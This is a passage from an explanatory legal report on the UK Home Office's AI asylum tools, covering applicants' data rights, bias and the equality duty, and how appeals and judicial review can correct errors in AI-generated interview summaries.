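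The Data Protection Act defines "inaccurate" as incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact, which is wider than the main test on the specialists' marking form. In the invented case of the woman who handed out leaflets, this definition would arguably cover the line about her voluntary return, because it left out her father's funeral. Article 16 also lets people have incomplete data completed where the purpose of the data requires it. She could use this to add the police visit to her sister's house, but she could not insist on adding every detail, since a summary has to leave out most of the interview.

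### The impact assessments

An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it begins processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In the DPIA, it must describe the processing, consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and explain how it will reduce the risks. Alex Norris told MPs in a written answer dated 13 April 2026, available on Parallel Parliament, that the Home Office had completed DPIAs for ACS and APS before the pilots. If so, it met the basic duty on time.

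The public has seen little of them. The department refused to release them in July 2025 because the tools were at an early stage, according to the legal opinion for the Open Rights Group. Another Home Office minister, Mike Tapp, told MPs on 20 April 2026 that the department had still not confirmed whether it would publish them, according to Parallel Parliament. By then, APS was already in use everywhere and ACS was about to be. By October, the Open Rights Group reported that the department had disclosed the documents only in redacted form.

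The redactions do not in themselves breach the UK GDPR, which does not require organisations to publish their DPIAs. Freedom of information law may also allow the Home Office to withhold them. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information, let the department withhold the DPIA for a facial matching project because it related to the formulation of government policy. The Home Office would struggle to make that argument about ACS now that every caseworker has it.

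The assessments may also no longer describe the tools, which would be a more serious problem. Organisations must review a DPIA when the risk changes, and the risk from ACS changed a great deal when caseworkers began to receive summaries that no specialist had read. A DPIA that relied on specialists to remove bad summaries would have been sound for the pilot but badly out of date by April 2026. Replacing GPT-4o with another model would also be a reason to review it. The date of the latest version would therefore be useful even if the Home Office redacted everything else.

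### The immigration exemption

Schedule 2 of the Data Protection Act lets the Home Office restrict some data rights when respecting them would be likely to harm immigration control. The Home Office could in principle use this exemption to refuse an applicant's request for an ACS summary. The courts have twice found the exemption unlawful, in cases brought by the Open Rights Group and the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in the UK.

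Parliament wrote the first version of the immigration exemption very broadly in 2018. After the 2021 ruling against it, the Open Rights Group's *Immigration Exemption judged unlawful, excessive, wrong by Court of Appeal* reported that the Home Office had relied on it in up to 72% of access requests. That figure comes from a campaign group, but it suggests that the department was not reserving the exemption for unusual cases.

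The Court of Appeal's *The3Million v SSHD* (2023) explains that the UK GDPR allows ministers to restrict data rights only through legislation that contains specific safeguards, and that the 2018 version of the immigration exemption had none. Ministers produced a second version in January 2022, which relied on a policy document for much of the protection. The High Court found it unlawful in March 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal that December, as Monckton Chambers' *Second Court of Appeal victory in immigration exemption challenge* (2023) reports.

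The present version of the exemption took effect on 8 March 2024. Under paragraph 4A of Schedule 2, the Home Office must decide whether to apply it case by case, separately for each right and afresh each time. It must consider the person's vulnerability and the UK's obligations under the Refugee Convention. It can apply the exemption only if respecting the right would create a substantial risk to immigration control, that risk outweighs the risk to the person's interests, and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Paragraph 4B requires it to record its reasons and tell the person, unless telling them could harm immigration control.

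The barristers write that they "cannot presently foresee" how the exemption could arise for ACS. They give little explanation, but guidance from the regulator, the ICO, supports them. *Immigration exemption* gives the example of a refused asylum seeker who asks for all their data in order to appeal. The Home Office is not investigating them and holds no secret intelligence about them, so the exemption does not apply and the department must disclose the data.

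The Home Office might rely on another of the ICO's examples, in which a traveller asks why an automatic passport gate turned them away. The department can refuse to explain how the gates work, because that could help people evade them. It might similarly argue that releasing summaries would reveal how ACS selects information and help applicants tailor their answers. But a summary of one interview reveals very little about the prompt, and the applicant has already been interviewed, so the link to immigration control would be much weaker than it is for a passport gate.

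The exemption is an even weaker defence of the policy of not telling any applicants about ACS. To rely on it, the Home Office would have had to weigh the risk separately for each person, and nothing it has said publicly suggests that it did. The reason it gave for the policy was also unrelated to immigration control.

The exemption does not cover the right to correct inaccurate data. The ICO says, for example, that the Home Office must correct a wrong date of birth even for someone it is investigating for an immigration offence. An applicant who knows about a mistake in a summary can therefore demand its correction, but applicants may need the right of access to find such mistakes.

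### When a decision counts as automated

The UK GDPR has extra rules for important decisions that a computer makes alone. Parliament rewrote them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. ACS reached all caseworkers two months later, so the new rules cover the whole period since then.

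The rules on automated decisions apply to a "significant decision" that involves "no meaningful human involvement". Refusing someone asylum is a significant decision. If the caseworker's involvement were not meaningful, the Home Office would have to tell the applicant about the automated decision, let them respond to and challenge it, and have a person intervene if they asked. Parliament relaxed the rules for many automated decisions but kept tighter limits on those that use special category data, as most asylum decisions would.

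The ICO's draft guidance, published for consultation in March 2026, requires human involvement to be active rather than token, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment software only supported decisions, but that the regulator's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement. An organisation's own description of its tool therefore does not settle whether human involvement is meaningful. Ministers can also specify by regulation when it counts as meaningful.

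ACS and APS probably fall outside these rules. Neither tool scores applicants or recommends an outcome, so a caseworker has to decide whether to believe applicants and whether they would be in danger. A caseworker who read only the summary would still have to make both judgements, even if they made them carelessly. The position would be different if caseworkers simply approved refusals that a model had drafted. The Chief Inspector found that some caseworkers had misused general chatbots in decision letters, which is closer to what the rules cover than anything ACS is designed to do.

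Parliament gave people an express right to learn about decisions made by a computer alone, but not about decisions a person makes after reading a computer-generated summary of the evidence. Applicants whose cases ACS summarises therefore have to rely on the ordinary rights of access and correction.

### How to request and correct a summary

An applicant or their lawyer can use these rights in sequence.

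| Step | Time limit | Can the immigration exemption prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the Home Office for the summary | One month, or up to three if the request is complex | Yes, but only after an individual assessment |
| Ask the Home Office to correct it | One month, or up to three if the request is complex | No |
| Complain to the Home Office | It must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days | No |
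| Complain to the ICO | The applicant can go to a tribunal if the ICO gives no update within three months | No |

The first step is a subject access request, which is free. The Home Office's guidance, *Request copies of personal information held in the borders, immigration and citizenship*, lists three kinds. A basic request produces digital records, such as the dates of applications and decisions, and might well miss the AI summary. A specific request is better because it can name up to five documents. The guidance's examples of these documents include an interview record but not an AI summary, although the list is not exhaustive.

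The applicant should therefore ask by name for the Asylum Case Summarisation tool's summary of their substantive interview, and give the date. They could use the other four places for the transcript, any corrections they sent, any specialist's review of the summary, and any APS questions and answers saved on their file. A precise request also makes it harder for the Home Office to miss the summary, since the law requires only a reasonable and proportionate search.

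The month starts when the Home Office has all the supporting documents, including photo identification and a signed letter of authority from the last six months. The department automatically rejects an online application if these documents do not arrive within seven days. Many asylum seekers have no passport, but the Home Office accepts a recent photograph from people without the usual documents.

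The best time to ask is soon after the interview, while a correction could still influence the decision. Someone who waits until they are refused will usually have only 14 days to appeal from inside the UK, so they should lodge the appeal without waiting for the summary. The Home Office may reply that it did not use ACS in the case or no longer holds the summary, but either reply would still give the applicant new information.

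The applicant then has to compare the summary with the transcript, and with the recording if the transcript looks wrong. Giving the number of the interview answer beside each mistake helps the Home Office check it quickly. The applicant should list any new evidence separately.

Applicants can send a correction request to the same unit that handles access requests. If their claim is still undecided, they should also send it to the caseworker, who might otherwise decide before the unit replies. Applicants can also ask the Home Office to stop using the summary while it checks the disputed facts. This right to restrict processing is weaker than the right to correction, because the immigration exemption can apply to it and the law lets organisations keep using the data for important reasons of public interest. But the caseworker loses little by setting the summary aside and reading the transcript.

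Correcting the summary after a refusal does not change the decision or, by itself, require the Home Office to reconsider the claim. The Home Office can also refuse to rewrite the caseworker's conclusions, which the applicant has to challenge on appeal. But a correction can help the applicant show where a mistake in the refusal letter came from. It also makes officials less likely to rely on the same mistake in a later claim, which matters because the Home Office keeps immigration records for many years.

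A refused applicant should get a copy of the original summary before asking for any changes, because if the Home Office replaced or deleted it, the applicant could lose the best evidence of what the caseworker had read. The applicant can ask the department to keep the original, clearly marked as inaccurate, alongside the corrected version.

If the Home Office refuses to help, the applicant can complain to its Office of the Data Protection Officer. Organisations have had a legal duty to run a complaints process since 19 June 2026, as the ICO's *Acknowledge the complaint* explains, and the Home Office published its own on 28 July. The applicant can then complain to the ICO, though the Home Office warns that the ICO is a regulator, not an ombudsman, and often uses complaints to build up a picture of an organisation's conduct. A single complaint may therefore do little for the applicant, though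 a series of similar complaints could lead to enforcement action. For a binding order about their own summary, the applicant can ask a court to make the Home Office comply. They can also claim compensation for distress and financial loss.

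## Unequal errors and the equality duty

An average failure rate can hide large differences between groups. For example, ACS could fail 15% of the time overall, but 10% for one nationality and 30% for another. The Home Office has published no failure rates by nationality, language, sex or type of claim, so outsiders cannot tell whether ACS's mistakes mainly affect particular groups. Under the Equality Act 2010, the department must properly consider that possibility even if no applicant can prove it.

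### Why some interviews may be harder to summarise

The Open Rights Group argued in January 2026 that applicants whose first language is not English face a greater risk of error. Most applicants speak through an interpreter, and the transcript records the interpreter's English. Many Afghans, for example, use a solar calendar in which most of 2016 was the year 1395. If an interpreter converts some dates and leaves others, a summary could put events in the wrong order, and the caseworker might think the applicant had changed his story. Speech recognition software often does worse with some accents, but this does not seem to be a source of error at present. Alex Norris told MPs on 21 April 2026 that the Home Office did not use AI to transcribe asylum interviews, according to Parallel Parliament.

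A model may also miss the significance of an unfamiliar custom. Suppose an Albanian man says that his uncle killed a neighbour and that the neighbour's family is now "owed blood". He means that they may kill him in revenge. If a summary calls this "a dispute with neighbours", it sounds like something the local police could sort out.

Torture survivors often tell their stories out of order, leave gaps or remember more later. A model condensing such an account may attach an injury to the wrong arrest, or make a late disclosure look like a contradiction. It may also make an unusual claim resemble a more common one. If a man fears his family because he has left their religion, the model might write that he fears the government.

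These explanations are plausible, but nobody has published a test of them on ACS. Caseworkers also treat applicants unequally without AI. Hertz, Byrne and Gammeltoft-Hansen note on Verfassungsblog that assumptions about memory, religion and sexual orientation already affect whether officials believe applicants. They think AI could reduce this arbitrariness or reproduce it. A summary that leaves out hesitations might even help an applicant if the caseworker would have taken those hesitations as a sign of lying.

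### What the pilot tested

The Home Office looked for bias by comparing the outcomes of claims that caseworkers decided with and without each tool. For ACS, it found no significant difference for the most common nationality, which it did not name. It admitted that the numbers were "too small to fully test for variation in outcome for all characteristics". For APS, it said outcomes were similar across nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, but gave no figures. It reported no results by sex, age or disability for either tool.

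Even for the most common nationality, the ACS test could probably have detected only a very large effect. If that nationality made up a third of the logged cases, there would have been about 111 cases with the tool and 32 without. If about half of those claims succeeded, the two groups' success rates would have had to differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

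The test also left out the summaries that specialists had withdrawn. If most of those had come from interviews in one language, the comparison of outcomes would not have shown it. The Home Office could have counted them by language and nationality but has not published such a count.

In a legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, barristers call it "unacceptable" to roll out the tools after bias testing that the Home Office knew was insufficient. A small pilot can't test every group, so it did nothing wrong by admitting the gap. Giving ACS to every caseworker a year after that admission, without publishing a larger test, is harder to defend.

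### What studies of other summaries have found

The clearest evidence that a summarising model can treat people differently comes from English social care. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took a London council's records of 617 older people and made a second version of each with the person's gender changed. For example, "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", but the age, home and difficulty walking stayed the same. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Because each pair of records described the same needs, any consistent difference between the summaries came from the model.

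Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma showed the largest differences of the four models. Its summaries of the male versions were more negative and included more about physical and mental health, while those of the female versions tended to understate the same needs. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes one pair in which the man's summary included cognitive decline and the risk of fractures, but the woman's presented them as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. A social worker who read only the summaries might have offered the man more help.

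Llama 3 and Gemma both came out in 2024, so an organisation cannot assume that a recent model has this bias or is free of it, and has to test the one it uses. The results for these two models are weak evidence about GPT-4o or whatever has replaced it in ACS. Rickman also used records of no more than 500 words, written in English by social workers, whereas asylum transcripts are much longer and mostly interpreted.

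Rickman had to exclude records whose meaning would change with the person's gender, including any that mentioned domestic violence. That was sensible for his purpose, but an applicant's sex, religion or nationality is often the reason for an asylum claim. Changing the sex of a woman who fled a forced marriage creates a different case, and changing her country alters the risk she faces. His method would therefore work for only some asylum interviews, and would leave out many where bias could do the most harm.

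*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to an asylum interview. Open-source models summarised 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans told their life stories, in sections averaging about 3,500 words. The summaries showed signs of both race and gender bias, including stereotypes about men who express emotion. One Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a summary turned this into "hatred for white people". A similar mistake could make a frightened applicant from a persecuted minority look like an extremist.

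Differences between the groups in that study could partly reflect differences in what people said. To test whether race and gender themselves affected the summaries, the researchers also told the models each speaker's race and gender, and the themes in the summaries changed. But the interviewees were Americans who spoke without interpreters, and nobody was deciding whether to believe them.

There is also some evidence about GPT-4o itself. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-4o and an older model on short texts that were identical except for the person's background, age and gender. It found little bias in GPT-4o's summaries, but did find bias when the model was asked to make decisions about the same people. This is mildly reassuring for ACS, which does not recommend a decision, but a long interview contains much more that a model could leave out than a short invented text does. *Large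 language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o with questions about the care of dying patients and concluded that its answers could perpetuate bias. Answering questions is closer to what APS does, but APS works from Home Office documents.

### What the equality duty requires

The public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act requires public bodies, whenever they carry out their functions, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between different groups. It covers age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Race includes nationality and ethnic origin. A public body can comply without achieving any particular result, but it must think seriously about these aims and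 find out enough to do so.

The Court of Appeal applied the duty to automated technology in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The police had breached the duty because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was worse at recognising women or people from ethnic minorities. Bridges did not have to prove that it was. The judges said that good processes lead to better decisions and "help to make public authorities accountable to the public".

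One of the police's excuses was that the manufacturer would not reveal, for commercial reasons, what data it had used to train the software. The court understood this, but held that the police still had to meet their own equality duty. In February 2026, the Home Office gave a similar reason for not describing the training data behind its asylum tools. It said the data was "proprietary information" belonging to the organisations that created the tools.

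The police also pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating bias, partly because people make mistakes too. The Home Office likewise relies on a caseworker to read the transcript and make the decision. That may reduce the harm from a biased summary, but after *Bridges* it does not excuse the department from finding out whether the summaries are biased.

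The Home Office still has a better defence than the police did. It wrote equality assessments before the pilots, compared outcomes for at least some nationalities, and recommended further monitoring. A court would have to decide whether these steps were enough for a national rollout.

### The exceptions for immigration

Schedule 18 of the Equality Act narrows the equality duty when a public body carries out immigration functions, because immigration law treats people of different nationalities differently by design. In this work, the Home Office does not have to consider how to advance equality of opportunity in relation to age, religion or belief, nationality, or ethnic or national origins. It must still consider the need to eliminate discrimination and foster good relations in relation to all of these characteristics. The whole duty applies to sex, disability, sexual orientation and the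 remaining characteristics.

Suppose ACS left out more important facts from interviews with Eritreans than from interviews with Iranians. The Home Office would have to consider whether this was unlawful discrimination, but not whether it should do more to give Eritreans equal opportunities. If ACS did worse with women's accounts of sexual violence, the Home Office would have to consider both questions.

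The barristers cite Schedule 3, which limits people's right to claim for discrimination in immigration cases, but do not mention Schedule 18 in their discussion of the duty. For nationality and ethnic origin, the Schedule 3 exception generally protects officials only when legislation or a minister has authorised the different treatment. It would probably not cover a tool that made more mistakes about Eritreans, because nobody would have authorised the mistakes. The Home Office could still try to justify the difference by arguing that the tool is a proportionate way to decide claims faster, but that would be difficult if a cheap safeguard could have reduced the difference.

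### The unpublished assessments

Public bodies often record how they have met the duty in an equality impact assessment (EIA). The Home Office wrote in its 2025 evaluation that the EIAs for both tools "demonstrate compliance" with the duty. Nobody outside government has been able to check this, because the department refused to release the EIAs in July 2025. Computing reports that the department also refused Foxglove's request for the ACS assessment.

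Norris told MPs that the department had completed the original assessments before the pilots, according to Parallel Parliament. In another answer there, on 20 April 2026, fellow minister Mike Tapp said the department was updating them and intended to publish the updated versions "in due course", once ACS was fully operational. ACS became operational on 27 April, but Illingworth found the assessments still unpublished on 23 October.

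The Home Office does publish such documents for other controversial technology, including an EIA for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement (Home Office, 2025), which it updated three months later. In June 2026, the ICO ruled that the department could withhold information about the evaluation of the asylum pilots, partly because this concerned policy formulation. But that ruling would not prevent the department from publishing the equality assessments voluntarily, as ministers say they intend to do.

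The barristers conclude that without an EIA they "cannot be satisfied" that the Home Office has met its duty. Their wording is cautious because the law does not require a public body to write or publish an EIA, and the missing documents may contain excellent analysis. The Open Rights Group is also cautious in its October report, saying that the tools "may not" meet the duty.

A public body has to consider equality before it makes a decision, and an EIA from before the pilots cannot have taken their results into account. A week before ACS went live, ministers said the Home Office was still updating the assessments. If it approved the rollout without finishing that work or otherwise considering the pilot results, it may have broken the law, even if the final assessments are thorough. In *TG* (2025), which the barristers cite, the High Court found that the Home Office had breached the duty through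 an inadequate assessment of asylum accommodation.

### Monitoring that could meet the duty

The equality duty continues after a tool is rolled out. In *DXK* (2024), another case about asylum accommodation, the High Court held that the Home Office had breached the duty by failing to monitor how it housed pregnant women and new mothers. Norris assured MPs that "comprehensive monitoring" of the AI tools was in place. But when an MP asked for details, his answer on Parallel Parliament listed expert testing of APS, an inbox for errors and the usual quality checks. He did not mention comparing results between groups, and said the approach for ACS was still "being set out" the day after the tool went live.

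The simplest improvement would be to record the applicant's nationality, interview language, sex, age, any known disability and type of claim whenever a specialist checks a summary. The Home Office could then compare failure rates between groups, along with the relevance scores that show whether important facts are missing. It would need many more checks than the 203 it made in four months. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 15% and 25%, specialists would have to check about 250 summaries from each group. If each check took an hour, comparing two groups would take one specialist about 14 weeks, a modest amount of work for a tool that every caseworker can use.

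A random sample would include few people from small groups, so the Home Office would have to select extra cases from those groups. It could also test the effect of interpretation by asking two interpreters to translate the same recorded interview and comparing the summaries. For characteristics that are irrelevant to a particular claim, it could use Rickman's method and change one detail in an old transcript. It would have to run each version several times, because the summaries vary by chance, and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

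The Home Office could meet the duty even if ACS failed more often for some groups than others. If it found that ACS did worse with interviews in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, it could have specialists check every summary of those interviews, or stop using the tool for them until it had fixed the problem. If it knew about the difference and carried on without good reason, it could also face claims for indirect discrimination, which is a practice that applies to everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

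## What an appeal or judicial review can put right

A refused applicant can usually appeal to a judge, who decides the claim again. An appeal can thus correct a wrong refusal that resulted from a bad AI summary, even if nobody discovers that the summary was bad. But the appeal judge does not decide whether the Home Office should have used the tool. That requires a judicial review, which is hard to bring for applicants who do not know that AI played a part in their case.

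### How an appeal can cure an error

The right of appeal comes from section 82 of the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002. Someone in the UK has 14 days to appeal, normally counted from when the Home Office sends the decision. The Home Office cannot remove them while the appeal is pending.

The First-tier Tribunal judge considers the claim afresh. The applicant gives evidence, usually through an interpreter, and a Home Office representative can question them. The judge reads the interview transcript and any new evidence, applies the same two-stage test as the caseworker, and decides whether the applicant would be at risk if removed now.

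In the invented case described earlier, the ACS summary left out the man's nine days in army detention. At his appeal he can describe the detention himself, and his lawyer can point to answer 87 in the transcript. If the judge believes him, he can win without anyone mentioning ACS.

He cannot win an appeal just because the caseworker missed answer 87. Section 84 of the 2002 Act limits an asylum appeal to whether removing the person would breach the UK's refugee, humanitarian protection or human rights obligations. A complaint that nobody told him about ACS would fail for the same reason. Until Parliament changed the law in 2014, people could also argue that a decision was "not in accordance with the law". The narrower grounds seldom hurt someone with a strong claim, but they give judges little reason to examine the tools. The statistics don't distinguish an appeal that corrects an AI error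 from one decided on a new medical report.

### How long appeals take and how many succeed

At the end of June 2026, 90,341 asylum appeals were waiting, more than 17 times as many as at the start of the decade (Jones, 2026, *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*). Four years earlier there were 6,319, according to the government's *How many people are in the UK asylum system*.

According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), asylum appeals that ended between April and June took an average of 72 weeks. The tribunal closed roughly 8,800 appeals in those three months and received about 11,700 new ones. At that rate it would need two and a half years to clear the queue even if nobody else appealed. An applicant who was refused asylum because of a bad summary may therefore wait well over a year for a judge to put it right.

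Judges allowed 39% of the asylum appeals they decided. This does not mean that 39% of refusals were wrong. People with weak cases may not appeal, and some appeals succeed because of evidence the caseworker never had. Still, the Home Office's own figures show that appeals and reconsiderations change many outcomes. For each year of claim from 2007 to 2022, the share of applicants granted protection or other permission to stay rose by between 8 and 29 percentage points after the first decision, according to *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?*

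Since 12 August 2026, a 24-week timeframe has applied to certain appeals, including those of people in asylum accommodation, according to GMIAU's *Decision times for immigration and asylum appeals* (2026). That is a third of the recent average, so the tribunal will have to hear many more cases or make other appellants wait longer. A faster hearing would also leave a lawyer less time to obtain the AI summary, since the Home Office can take up to three months to answer a complex access request.

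### Who an appeal does not help

Some applicants have no right of appeal. The Home Office can certify a claim as "clearly unfounded", which means that it is bound to fail. People could once appeal against such a decision from abroad, but for claims made since 28 June 2022 a certificate removes the right of appeal completely, leaving only judicial review.

The department must certify claims from certain countries, including Albania, unless it is satisfied that they are not clearly unfounded. This makes an omission from a summary especially dangerous. If the caseworker reads only a summary that turns the invented Albanian's blood feud into a quarrel between neighbours, his claim may look hopeless and be certified, in which case no judge will hear him explain what he meant.

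Other people have a right of appeal but lose it by missing the deadline. The tribunal can accept a late appeal if there is a good reason, but the applicant has to ask for this and explain the delay. Between April and June 2026, about 1,500 cases, or 9% of those closed by the tribunal's immigration and asylum chamber, were invalid or out of time. This figure covers every kind of immigration appeal, and the published summary does not give a separate number for asylum.

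An applicant without a lawyer may appeal in time and still miss the error. Legal aid can pay for an asylum appeal if the person has little money and a reasonable case, but there are too few legal aid lawyers. Someone without a lawyer would have to compare a refusal letter with a 50-page transcript, both in English. They might notice that the letter mentions an arrest they never described, but they are less likely to notice that it leaves out something they did say, particularly if they do not know which facts matter in law.

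The refusal letter also influences what the appeal is about. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, held in *Lata* (2023) that the parties must identify the main issues in dispute and that the First-tier judge can generally concentrate on them. In practice, the parties start from the Home Office's reasons for refusal when they identify these issues.

Suppose the caseworker refused the woman who handed out leaflets, citing inconsistent accounts of the arrest that ACS had invented. Her appeal might begin with an argument about an event she never claimed had happened, which a good lawyer would settle with the transcript. But the police visit to her sister's house, which the summary left out, might get little attention because the refusal letter does not mention it. If she emphasises the visit at the hearing, the Home Office's representative may suggest that she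 is changing her story.

An appeal is also less able to correct a gap in the interview, such as a danger the caseworker never asked about because APS had left it out. The applicant can raise that danger on appeal, but the Home Office may ask why they did not mention it earlier.

### The country note that nobody could find

A Moroccan woman's case shows that a fresh hearing can repeat an error instead of correcting it. Betty de G. (2026) describes the case in *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme*, written for the news site Bladi.net and based on a Guardian report of 28 July.

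The woman says she fled Morocco after being forced to marry as a child and then suffering rape and serious violence. She fears that her husband, whom she describes as a powerful convicted criminal, will kill her. The Home Office refused her and her child asylum, citing a July 2021 CPIN on Morocco that supposedly showed they could return safely. The first judge relied on the same reference and dismissed her appeal.

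She took the case to the Upper Tribunal. The note was not in the public archives, and the Home Office's specialist team could not confirm that it existed. In a decision of 14 July 2026, the judge wrote that the note seemed never to have existed. He thought the refusal letter had features consistent with the use of AI, which might have invented the reference, but said this was not yet proven. He compared relying on the note to relying on false evidence, and found a procedural irregularity.

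The Home Office eventually produced a different, internal note that it had never given to the tribunal. That note did not conclude that Morocco was safe for a woman in her position. Her case was continuing at the end of July.

Nobody has shown that ACS or APS was involved. ACS would not have needed to cite a CPIN, and APS searches real CPINs, so it is less likely to invent one than a general chatbot that doesn't look them up. The refusal may also have come before July 2025, when every caseworker had APS, because by July 2026 the woman had already been through one appeal and begun another. The caseworker could instead have misused ChatGPT or Copilot, as the Chief Inspector found some had done in decision letters, or simply made a mistake.

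The case is still relevant to both tools because it shows that a false statement can get past a caseworker and then a judge, even when anyone could check it. The Home Office's *CPIN Purpose methodology and use* says that these notes fulfil a legal duty to give caseworkers reliable country information, so a judge has good reason to trust a reference to one. An error about what an applicant said in an interview would be harder for an outsider to notice, because only the two sides have the transcript.

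In a similar case in Canada, a Federal Court judge found that such an error had undermined a decision about a man who has lived there since 2016 (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*).

### Judicial review of one decision

In a judicial review, a court asks whether a public body acted lawfully. The grounds include unfairness and ignoring relevant evidence. If the claimant succeeds, the court cancels the decision and the Home Office has to make it again. The claimant does not normally get refugee status from the review itself.

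Claimants must apply for judicial review promptly, and within three months at the latest. They also need the court's permission to go ahead, for which they must show an arguable case. Most immigration claims go to the Upper Tribunal instead of the High Court. Bringing a claim does not automatically stop a removal, so someone facing a flight may also have to ask for an urgent order.

Judicial review is a last resort, so judges usually refuse permission to someone who could appeal instead. The man whose detention was omitted would therefore have to appeal, even though his best legal point might be that the caseworker ignored answer 87. The Albanian whose claim the Home Office certified has no appeal, so he could go straight to judicial review. His lawyer would have to show that a judge might have allowed an appeal if there had been one. This test is fairly easy to meet, and one properly explained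 sentence about a blood feud might be enough.

The Home Office has another defence because, since 2015, courts have generally had to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. In the Albanian's case, the department might say that it would have certified the claim anyway because the police can protect people from blood feuds. This defence is strongest when a summary got a minor fact wrong and the caseworker gave several other reasons, and weaker when the error affected whether the caseworker believed the applicant, since it is hard to say what someone would have decided after reading a different account. Judges can still grant a remedy for reasons of exceptional public interest.

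Few claims get as far as a ruling. The Upper Tribunal decided about 1,200 applications for permission in immigration cases between April and June 2026, and allowed 14% to continue, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. It held only 34 final hearings, and claimants won 47% of those. These figures leave out urgent cases. Some strong claims never reach a hearing because the Home Office agrees to reconsider its decision. That may be what the applicant wants, but it means no judge examines what went wrong.

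### Challenging the practice as a whole

A claimant could instead challenge the Home Office's general use of ACS or APS. The rule that claimants should appeal before seeking judicial review would be less of an obstacle, because an appeal judge cannot decide whether the department should tell applicants about its use of AI or whether it has tested its tools for bias.

The three-month time limit for judicial review could be a problem for an organisation that wants to challenge the rollout decision now. ACS became fully operational on 27 April 2026, so three months from the rollout ended in late July, and the organisation would need a good reason for the delay. An individual applicant is in a better position. In *Badmus* (2020), which concerned the pay of immigration detainees who worked in detention centres, the Court of Appeal held that time ran from when the policy affected each person, not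 from when the Home Office adopted it. Someone whose interview ACS summarised in November could rely on that reasoning.

The claimant would also have to deal with *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021). A man with convictions for child sex offences challenged Home Office guidance on when the police should disclose such convictions to parents and others. He argued that the guidance did not make clear enough that the police should usually hear from the offender first. The Supreme Court rejected his challenge and held that a policy is unlawful if it authorises or approves unlawful conduct by those who follow it. A court should not strike down a policy just because some officials may apply it badly, or because clearer wording would have prevented mistakes.

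The judges gave three examples of guidance that would fail this test. It might state the law wrongly in a way that leads officials to break it. The authority might fail in a duty to explain the law accurately. Or the authority might choose to issue guidance that claims to give a full account of the law but misleads people by leaving something out.

This makes it difficult to challenge ACS on the ground that caseworkers do not read the transcript. The Home Office's stated policy, which is correct in law, is that they must read everything, so if some of them skip pages, they are breaking the policy. A claimant would need evidence that the department's real instructions were different, for example that it set a target that left too little time to read a long transcript, or trained caseworkers to treat the summary as enough.

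*R (A)* is much less of a problem for a challenge to the lack of notice. If the duty of fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants about AI, caseworkers act unlawfully every time they follow its policy of not telling them. The claimant would not need to prove how often summaries are wrong, although the failures in the live checks would help show why notice matters.

A claim under the equality duty would also avoid most of the difficulty because, as in *Bridges*, it would be about the public body's own failure to investigate.

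Winning a judicial review would not necessarily stop the Home Office from using the tools. A court can declare a practice unlawful and leave the department to correct it. Since 2022, courts have also been able to delay the effect of an order cancelling a decision, or make the order apply only to the future. Past refusals would probably stand unless the applicants challenged them. A judge might be reluctant to go further if that meant reopening thousands of cases.

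In March 2026, the barristers who advised the Open Rights Group expected challenges to the use of AI in public decisions to reach the courts "in due course". In its October recommendations, the group asks the Home Office to suspend both tools and help affected applicants, but does not mention legal action.

### Proving that AI affected a case

The Home Office holds almost all the evidence about how its tools work, and has published little of it. A lawyer who suspects that a summary led to a refusal needs to find out whether ACS produced one, what it contained and whether the caseworker relied on it.

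The tribunal's ordinary rules do not help much. In an appeal, the Home Office has to supply the refusal letter, the interview record and any unpublished document that the letter refers to or the department relies on. If the letter does not mention an ACS summary, the department can say the summary falls outside this list.

*Nimo* (2020) supports that position. The Upper Tribunal held that the Home Office does not have to disclose an interviewer's comments in every appeal about a suspected marriage of convenience. The Home Office's general duty in an appeal is not to knowingly mislead the judge. An ACS summary is much like an interviewer's comments, because it is an internal account of an interview whose full record the applicant already has. The judge can still order disclosure, and might do so if the lawyer can point to a statement in the refusal letter that has no source in the transcript.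 A vague suspicion that AI was involved would probably not be enough.

In a judicial review, the Home Office has a wider duty of candour. It must give the court a full and accurate account of how it made the decision, including facts that damage its case. If the claimant said that the caseworker relied on a false summary, the department would have to say whether the caseworker used ACS and would probably have to produce the summary. In a challenge to the practice as a whole, it might also have to disclose training materials, internal test results and specialists' relevance scores.

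The duty of candour covers only what matters to the issues in the case. The prompt would be relevant to a claim that ACS systematically leaves out certain facts, but hardly to a claim that applicants should know about ACS. The Home Office could also ask to redact the prompt or show it only to the lawyers. It could not simply repeat its refusals under freedom of information law, because the court decides for itself what disclosure a fair hearing needs.

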